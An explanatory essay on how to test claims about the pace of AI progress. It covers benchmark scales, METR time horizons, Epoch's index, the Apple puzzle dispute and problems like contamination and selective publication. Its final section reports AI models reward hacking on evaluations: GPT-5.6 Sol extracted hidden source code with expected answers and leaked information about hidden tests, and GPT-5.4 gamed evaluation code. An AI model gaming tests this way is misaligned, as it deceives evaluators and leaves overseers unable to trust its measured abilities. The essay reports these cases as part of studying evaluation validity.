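| Date | By when? | The end of 2027, counting from the start of that year |
| Rival hypothesis | What happens if the claim is wrong? | The index gains another 14 to 15 points |
| Result that counts against it | What would make its defenders give it up? | A gain of more than 10 points |

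A gain of 7 points or less would support this claim, and a gain between 7 and 10 would be inconclusive. Counting unreleased models can change the conclusion, and growth looks faster when the baseline is an unusually slow period.

When people turn a slogan into a testable claim, they most often leave out the rival hypothesis. A result supports the claim only if the rival predicts a different one. "Language models will still make silly mistakes in 2027" will very probably come true, but people who think progress is speeding up expect it too, so it wouldn't be evidence that progress is slowing.

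A precise claim can fail even when its author was right about something important. For example, progress could slow only on kinds of work that the ECI doesn't cover, and the claim in the table would then fail. To reduce this risk, someone can make several claims about different quantities, provided they say beforehand how many need to come true.

### Three meanings of "scaling has stopped working"

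"Scaling has stopped working" could mean that the scaling law has broken, that better text prediction no longer makes models more capable, or that developers can't afford the next step. These hypotheses predict different results if a developer pretrains a new model with the same methods and ten times the compute of the last one.

| Hypothesis | Pretraining loss | Gain on practical tasks | Compute for the next model |
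|---|---|---|---|
| The scaling law has broken | Higher than the law predicts | Smaller than from earlier tenfold increases | Could still grow |
| Lower loss no longer brings more ability | As predicted | Smaller than from earlier tenfold increases | Could still grow |
| Scaling works but costs too much | As predicted | As large as before | Stops growing |

The developer would need to test the models right after pretraining, because later reinforcement learning could make up for a poor result and obscure what the extra pretraining had contributed.

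A disappointing product wouldn't distinguish between the three, because any of them could lead to one, as could a decision to save money by releasing a smaller model. The pretraining loss would at least show whether the law had broken, but outsiders rarely get to see it.

### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's confidence in a claim. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

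odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a disappointing release is 60% likely if progress is slowing and 40% likely if it isn't. These numbers are invented, but the 40% allows for companies disappointing people by overselling a product. A disappointing release should then multiply the odds of a slowdown by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Someone who thought a slowdown was 50% likely (odds of 1 to 1) should move to 60% (3 to 2), and someone who thought it was 20% likely should move to about 27%. GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025 was this kind of evidence, and with numbers like these it shouldn't have settled for anyone whether progress was slowing.

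Anyone who counts disappointing releases as evidence of a slowdown has to count good ones as evidence against it. A good release has a 40% chance under a slowdown and a 60% chance without one, so seeing one should move even odds of a slowdown to 2 to 3.

Weak evidence can add up. Six disappointing releases in a row would multiply the odds of a slowdown by about 11 if they were independent of each other. They usually aren't, because a single chip shortage could hold back several companies at once. One well-chosen test can shift the odds more than all six releases. A result that is 60% likely under a slowdown and only 5% likely without one multiplies the odds by 12.

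### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported an experiment that critics of reasoning models took as definitive evidence that the models don't really reason. The team had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. The models had possibly seen the older questions in training, so the team turned to puzzles, which they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

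"The Illusion of Thinking" used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In Checker Jumping, two rows of counters swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a new order.

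Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the models whose limits the team reported. A simulator checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparison was between reasoning models and closely matched versions without extended reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off.

The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on harder ones, and both scored about zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Around that point they also started using fewer tokens, though they had plenty left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The team concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

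Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment's design explained most of the failures. (He says Claude Opus did most of the writing.) River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple's team had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Long Tower of Hanoi answers could exceed the output limit, and in someone else's replication a model had written that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

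Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's team has since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and a three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. The output limit explains much less. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers objected, he corrected his estimate to 12 or 13 disks. At his figure of 10 tokens a move, a list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens.

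Lawsen then argued that models stop on their own well before they reach the limit. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 10 disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 100. A model that merely cut its answer short should have made no mistakes before it stopped. Shojaee and colleagues also note that standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data. If so, the program test shows that a model can state the method, which is different from being able to carry it out.

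Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length no longer mattered, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the model could solve them with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The Tower of Hanoi failures reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* were therefore real, but the results from its largest River Crossing puzzles were badly misleading.

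### Not knowing the method, or slipping while using it

A model could fail a long puzzle because it doesn't understand the method or because it makes occasional slips while carrying it out. Either would produce a sharp drop in accuracy, since adding disks adds moves, and each move is another chance to slip. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are, its chance of a perfect answer is 73% with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and 0.6% with 9.

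In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They had predicted that accuracy would fall gradually if models really reason and abruptly if they match patterns. Stating rival predictions is good practice, but their paper also includes the calculation above, in which a small, constant error rate is enough to cause abrupt failure. The sharp drops therefore can't show which hypothesis is right.

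In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a test that does separate the two explanations. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The models had nothing to plan, and nearly all of them got the first step right, but accuracy still fell as the task went on.

The team then tested two explanations. Long conversations might cause errors by themselves, or a model might make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. They rewrote the conversation so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as they added errors, so both length and earlier mistakes matter. Recent reasoning models weren't affected by earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100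 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Later work on Apple's puzzles also points to slips, though they are unevenly spread. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the best strategy in the prompt and recorded the errors at each step. OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate throughout the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. Different models struggled with largely different steps, which suggests that the puzzle contains no barrier common to all of them.

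Other software can remove the limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They handled each move separately, calling the model repeatedly until one answer was ahead by enough votes. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still collapse on long problems when unaided, but do much better if they can write and run code. Whether the limit matters therefore depends on whether the claim is about a model alone or with its usual tools.

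*The Illusion of Thinking* showed that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions unaided. Its suggestion of "fundamental barriers" has held up less well. The study was always weak evidence of a slowdown, because it tested only one generation of models and so couldn't measure a rate of progress. People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress would both have predicted that the models would fail at some puzzle size, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the result barely favors either view. A test of pace would give each new generation the same puzzles under the same conditions and record the size at which it fails.

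### Failed predictions and moving goalposts

A failed prediction rarely refutes a view, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Apple's team assumed that every puzzle had a solution, that models were trying to give complete answers, and that wrong moves reflected poor reasoning. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models' scores of zero on those puzzles were not evidence about their reasoning.

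Defenders of any view can explain away a result that contradicts it. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gained only 5 points in 2027, people who expect steady progress could blame a chip shortage or argue that companies were holding back their best models. Either excuse might be true, and each can be checked separately. Figures for chip deliveries, for instance, could help test whether there was a shortage.

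Changing a test becomes goalpost moving when people do it after seeing the result and carry on as if their original prediction hadn't failed. Both sceptics and defenders of continued progress do this. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was once a famous standard for machine intelligence, and sceptics lost interest in it as chatbots got better at conversation. One essay in defence of continued progress suggested that if scaling laws fail, people may need a new metric to show what is still growing exponentially, but someone who can choose the metric afterwards will nearly always find one that is.

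Changing a test can be reasonable, since some tests turn out to be bad. But the person changing it should admit that the old prediction failed, explain what was wrong with the test, and make a new prediction that could also fail.

Researchers can register a test by publishing the claim, method, scoring rule and threshold before anyone runs it, which makes later changes easier to spot. They can also list their assumptions and plan a check for each. Apple's team could have first run a solver on every River Crossing puzzle to check that it had a solution. They could also have asked models to copy out a correct list of 1,023 moves, since a model that can copy the list but can't produce it isn't failing because of length. A registered test can still be a bad one, but critics have a chance to find its faults before anyone has a result to defend.

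Some claims aren't ready to register. In an online exchange after the release of GPT-5, a forum poster argued that benchmarks measure "shallow thinking", the use of knowledge and judgement a model already has, and that "deep thinking", the ability to form new insights, had hardly improved. A commenter replied that similar arguments had failed for years and that a new one had to explain why it was different. The poster thought his did. He admitted that he couldn't prove his case and knew no way to measure deep thinking except personal judgement, but he insisted that nobody had proved him wrong either.

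He was right about that, but only because he hadn't said what would prove him wrong. If a model solved a famous open problem, a defender could call the work a very long search and keep the claim. The commenter's standard has a problem too, because if a record of failed predictions always outweighs a new argument, nobody will recognise a real slowdown until it is well under way.

The author could make his claim testable by asking specialists to choose unsolved problems from their own fields that they think need a new idea. Models and other specialists would work on the problems for the same amount of time, and judges would decide whether each answer contained a new insight without knowing who wrote it. The author would have to say beforehand what result would change his mind, such as models producing insights on at least a third as many problems as the specialists. The test would still rely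 on judgement, but not his. Repeating it with fresh problems of similar difficulty for each new generation of models would show whether their deep thinking was improving, and how fast.

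## Choosing the quantity and the scale

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% in one year, then 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three. The gains are 23, 15 and 7 points, which looks like a slowdown. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, rise from 1 to about 2.7, 7.3 and 19, which looks like progress speeding up. Because the odds multiply by roughly 2.7 each year, their natural logarithm, known as the logistic scale, rises from 0 to about 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress.

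Choosing between these readings requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses temperature as an example. People picked two familiar reference points, the freezing and boiling of water, and defined a scale on which differences can be compared, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Claims that progress is "slowing" or "accelerating" need an interval scale because they compare one gain with another. A claim like "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

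Nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability is even an interval scale. The two main measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, borrow from item response theory, the statistics that testing agencies use to estimate ability from exam answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who objected in 1975 to reading too much into such estimates because stretching or squeezing the ability scale in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model.

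### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method that Epoch uses to join many benchmarks into one scale. It rests on one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α reflects how narrow a range of ability the benchmark covers. With a slope of 1, models that are one, two and three units above the difficulty score 73%, 88% and 95%, as in the opening example. Solving for capability gives:

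C = D + (1 ÷ α) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

One score isn't enough to find C, since D and α are unknown too. But if two models are tested on the same benchmark, D cancels out, and the difference in their C values is the difference in their log odds divided by α. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

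The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 is at about 2.65 on that scale and at 150 on Epoch's public index. This difference alone is harmless, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zeros and units, and both are interval scales.

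The assumptions behind the formula matter more. It assumes that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Several Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. It also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve. They can't determine from their data which is right. If the straight line is, equal gains in score mean equal gains in capability, and the opening example would be a slowdown after all.

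### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used human working time as the measure of difficulty. They collected 170 tasks, ranging from a multiple-choice question about file names that takes three seconds to programming jobs that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran each AI model about eight times on each one. Then they fitted this formula:

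chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people (an average over those who succeeded), h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of inferring it from AI scores, so the horizon is in minutes, which have a real zero and a real unit.

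The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 AI models on METR's later suite of 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning a half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises.

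Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But if they are right, a doubling within the flat stretch is a smaller improvement than a doubling beyond it, so progress would be speeding up even if the doubling time stayed constant across both.

The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. Multiplying every task time by the same number would shift all the horizons but leave their growth rate unchanged. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* raises a more basic worry, that difficulty may work so differently for people and AI that a common scale is unrealistic.

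Epoch's rule of thumb is that five index points correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. The rule works because capability on Epoch's scale closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating the two explained 85% of the variation. Progress looks gradual on charts of the index and very rapid on charts of the horizon largely because their vertical axes differ.

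### The success threshold

Marcus has objected to METR's 50% bar, and it's easy to see why. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed at every other job. With natural logarithms in METR's formula, the horizon at any other success rate p is:

horizon at p = h ÷ (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so a model with a slope of 1 has a 50% horizon four times as long as its 80% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) took about the same ratio from METR's results, and Kwa and colleagues put the ratio at four to six. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was nearly 11 on METR's original suite, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Extending the same curve would give a 95% horizon of under two minutes, although Kwa and colleagues think they have too few tasks to measure horizons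 at such high success rates.

Marcus's objection therefore counts strongly against reading the headline figure as the length of job someone can hand over to AI, but less against claims about pace. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two double equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

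Opus 4.5 looks like an exception, because its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. Either it was unusually inconsistent for its level, or METR's estimate of its slope was off. Nguyen and Fithian provide some evidence for the second explanation. On 11 of 12 measures, a version of the formula with one slope for all models was better than METR's version, which has separate slopes, at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to. One model's unusual gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is therefore weak evidence that reliability has stopped improving, and a gap that kept widening over several generations of models would be much better evidence.

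### Lewis's argument that capability has "no good y-axis"

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that people can't say whether AI is "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" because no available measure is an interval scale of capability. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to match what people care about. Loose connections are enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. Saying how much better would require both connections to be nearly exact, and nobody thinks the first pupil is 50% better at maths.

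The curve in Epoch's formula, which statisticians call the link function, sets the size of the gaps between models. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem on its own, since the index values and a simple ranking of the models have a correlation of about 0.97. He is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve. Chess puzzles and science questions might relate to general ability in quite different ways, and without a shared curve the data establish only the order of the models.

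He also points out that researchers design benchmarks to separate current models from each other and from those they expect soon, so the tests change along with the models. If capability is levelling off but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and the index could keep rising in a straight line. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if the curves have the same shape.

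Lewis applies this to the apparent speed-up of 2024. Ho and colleagues dated it to April on Epoch's scale and noted that METR's horizon seemed to accelerate at about the same time. Lewis suggests that both may have changed because researchers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, in which case one does not confirm the other. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 lean towards maths, coding and multi-step problems, and by his calculation their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average.

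METR's suite also combines very short tasks, which take people seconds, with much longer ones. The horizon starts growing faster at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. Long tasks separate models more sharply because they consist of many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 97% raises its chance of completing 20 steps in a row from 36% to 54%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once the measured horizon depended mostly on the long tasks.

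Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", which seems right. Steeper slopes could also mean that the newer benchmarks are sharper and that the formula corrected for this properly. There is also some evidence from METR that the join may not be the whole explanation. If it were, the longer tasks alone should have shown the faster rate all along. On those tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the long-run trend, while on the full suite the models of 2024 alone gave a rate about 45% faster. Both series are short, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would be to recalculate Epoch's index, scoring each model only on benchmarks that predate it. If the 2024 speed-up disappeared, and not merely because there was less data, Lewis's explanation would look much stronger.

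Most people who commented on the essay agreed with it, and one wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees too. Another replied that temperature isn't simple either, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage by finding measurements that predict the outcomes they need and checking that those measurements still predict them.

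Epoch is more confident. In its FAQ, according to Lewis, it treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and treats changes in the trend as real. One of Epoch's own results fits poorly with this. Ho and colleagues estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggest that people noticed the later step less because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that there is too little data on early models. Lewis argues that the step sizes come from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match anyone's impression.

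Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, because a dollar of revenue means something in itself. But that doesn't make it safe to extrapolate a revenue trend. A commenter noted that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Claims that need only an order

If Lewis is right, people can trust the measures to rank models but not to show how far apart the models are. Several claims about the pace of progress would still hold.

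| Claim | Is a ranking enough? |
|---|---|
| The frontier has stopped improving | Yes, if the tests can still separate the best models |
| One company is nine months behind another | Yes, because it compares dates at which models reached the same level |
| A model will pass a given test by 2028 | Yes |
| Progress is slowing, steady or speeding up | No |
| The latest release was a bigger step than the one before | No |
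| The pace suddenly changed in 2024 | Partly |

Smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight line, but it can't add or remove the sharp corner that a sudden change in rate produces. If the rate doubled overnight in April 2024, it doubled on every smooth version of the scale. Lewis therefore needs a join in the tests to explain the speed-up away, because a different link function wouldn't be enough. However, a corner is hard to tell from a gentle bend when there are only a few noisy points.

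Some conclusions hold on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon gains fewer minutes each year, its percentage growth is falling too, so progress is slowing on both scales. Progress is speeding up on both if the doubling time gets shorter, because the time horizon is then also gaining more minutes each year. But when the doubling time is constant, the conclusion depends on the scale, since progress is steady on a logarithmic scale and accelerating on a linear one.

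Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were a direct scale of capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the explosive growth in horizons may come from the human side of the comparison, because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

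Lewis grants that some scales are more sensible than others, and that people can sometimes tell that one gap is larger than another. Anyone can still test a claim about a named quantity, such as the claim that Epoch's index will gain more than 7 points in 2027. His argument applies to the further step of drawing conclusions about "AI progress" from the index.

### TasteVal: two trends from the same runs

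A benchmark from October 2026 shows how much the choice of quantity can matter. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well someone chooses experiments and learns from the results when the problem is fixed, which is part of what researchers call taste. They wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could train on them. One example task, which is not in the benchmark, is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

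The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, normally six times per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had the same computing time and the same AI to run their experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard for comparison.

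Each run received two scores. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the model matches the expert's 40-hour result after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. If the expert passed the model's 40-hour result after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 0.25. The performance multiplier compares only the final results, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1.

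| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change in trend. Someone could therefore use the same runs to claim either a dramatic acceleration or no change, depending on which multiplier they chose.

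The two trends can differ because extra compute improves results less and less late in a run. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5's final results were about 3% better than Opus 5.0's, but its compute multiplier was 78% higher. The two measures can also rank models differently. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to think longer between experiments got better final results than Opus 5.5 (1.29) but a lower compute multiplier (2.11), though the margins of error overlap.

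The acceleration in compute saved looks fairly solid for these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn compared older and newer models through intermediate reference models, the kind of link that worries Lewis. When they instead compared every model directly to the experts, and when they varied the analysis in other ways, the typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence for a constant trend in final results is weaker. The most likely date for a change was again December 2025, and a constant trend would produce a jump as large as the one they saw about 12% of the time by chance. With eight tasks, the analysis could easily miss a moderate acceleration.

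Both trends come from research tasks that are tidier than most research. They have quick, clear scores and fit on one chip, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component.

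A laboratory that is short of chips should care most about compute saved, since a multiplier of 2 helps it as much as running its experiments twice as fast. Forecasts of AI-driven research use this kind of quantity and are sensitive to it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their 2026 trend into the AI Futures Project's model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The performance multiplier is the better guide for someone who wants the best possible result from a fixed budget. On that measure, the newest models are only modestly ahead of the best human attempts.

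## Whether benchmark gains are real gains

A benchmark score can rise because the models have improved, but also because they have seen the questions before or found a way to cheat. It can stop rising because the questions have become too easy or were faulty from the start. Any of these problems makes a single score misleading, but they distort a claim about the pace of progress only if they affect newer and older models differently.

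The invented scores below show models whose progress is slowing. An error that adds 10 points to every score leaves the yearly gains unchanged. If the error instead grows from zero in year 2 to 5 points in year 3 and 13 in year 4, progress looks steady.

| Year | Deserved score | With 10 points added every year | With a growing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
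| 4 | 57 | 67 | 70 |

A shrinking error makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose developers began keeping leaked questions out of their training data in year 5, and the deserved score rose to 60. The published score in the last column would fall from 70 to 60, and AI would seem to be getting worse.

### Contamination and training aimed at the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Tests made from public material are especially prone to it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. But the original human fix is also public, and many AI developers train their models on these projects.

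OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models could reproduce benchmark material from memory. For each problem, GPT-5 received the human repair and had 15 turns with each of three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to elicit details of that repair. A separate model judged how much each one revealed, and a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. In one example, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID.

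OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it's hard to tell how much the leaks raised scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, 6.2% of the benchmark, that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The best score had risen by 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If earlier models had solved none of the 31, leaks could explain roughly the whole rise. But earlier models probably trained on much of the same public code and solved some of them too, in which case leaks had already raised the earlier scores and would explain less of the rise.

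Contamination probably distorts a trend most in the first years after a test appears. Models trained before the test came out can't have the test itself in their training data, and later models train on more and more copies and discussions of it. Once the training data of every new model includes nearly all of the test, the inflation in scores should stop growing.

Developers can also train for a test without having its answers. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different shares of Arena data while keeping the training budget fixed. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The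 model had mostly improved at the kind of request Arena users make, and a chart of Arena scores would make that look like general progress.

### Publishing only the best score

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. From January to March 2025, Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

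Each score depends partly on luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average, even when the versions tested are identical. If luck moves scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score from two identical versions will be about 6 points too high on average. The best of 10 will be about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

To see how large the effect was, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated the practice, but its paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

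If a company tests 10 versions of every model and publishes only the best score, it inflates all its scores by about the same amount, so its trend doesn't change. The trend is distorted only while the number of versions grows, and each extra version soon adds less. In the bell-curve example, going from one version to 10 adds 15 points, but going from 10 to 27 adds only 5 more. Selective publication can therefore create a false jump between two releases, but it's a poor explanation for years of rising scores.

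Most of the team, including Hooker, the critic of scaling, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team disclosed that Cohere had submitted models. Their motives don't affect the scores of the two identical copies, but a single pair is not enough to show how large the effect usually is.

### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns the score in a way the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

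| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Scoring a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

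METR nevertheless judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, partly because of the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible guess about Sol, but it isn't evidence that the trend continued.

Scoring rules can change the trend too. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which its publisher labels AI-generated, gives OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours when exploits count as successes. If those figures are right, the horizon roughly doubled from GPT-5.4 to Sol under the usual rule, but rose about twentyfold when exploits counted.

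The usual rule can also hide progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's 11.3-hour horizon is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February. If newer models increasingly cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly, the measured horizon could stall while their abilities keep growing.

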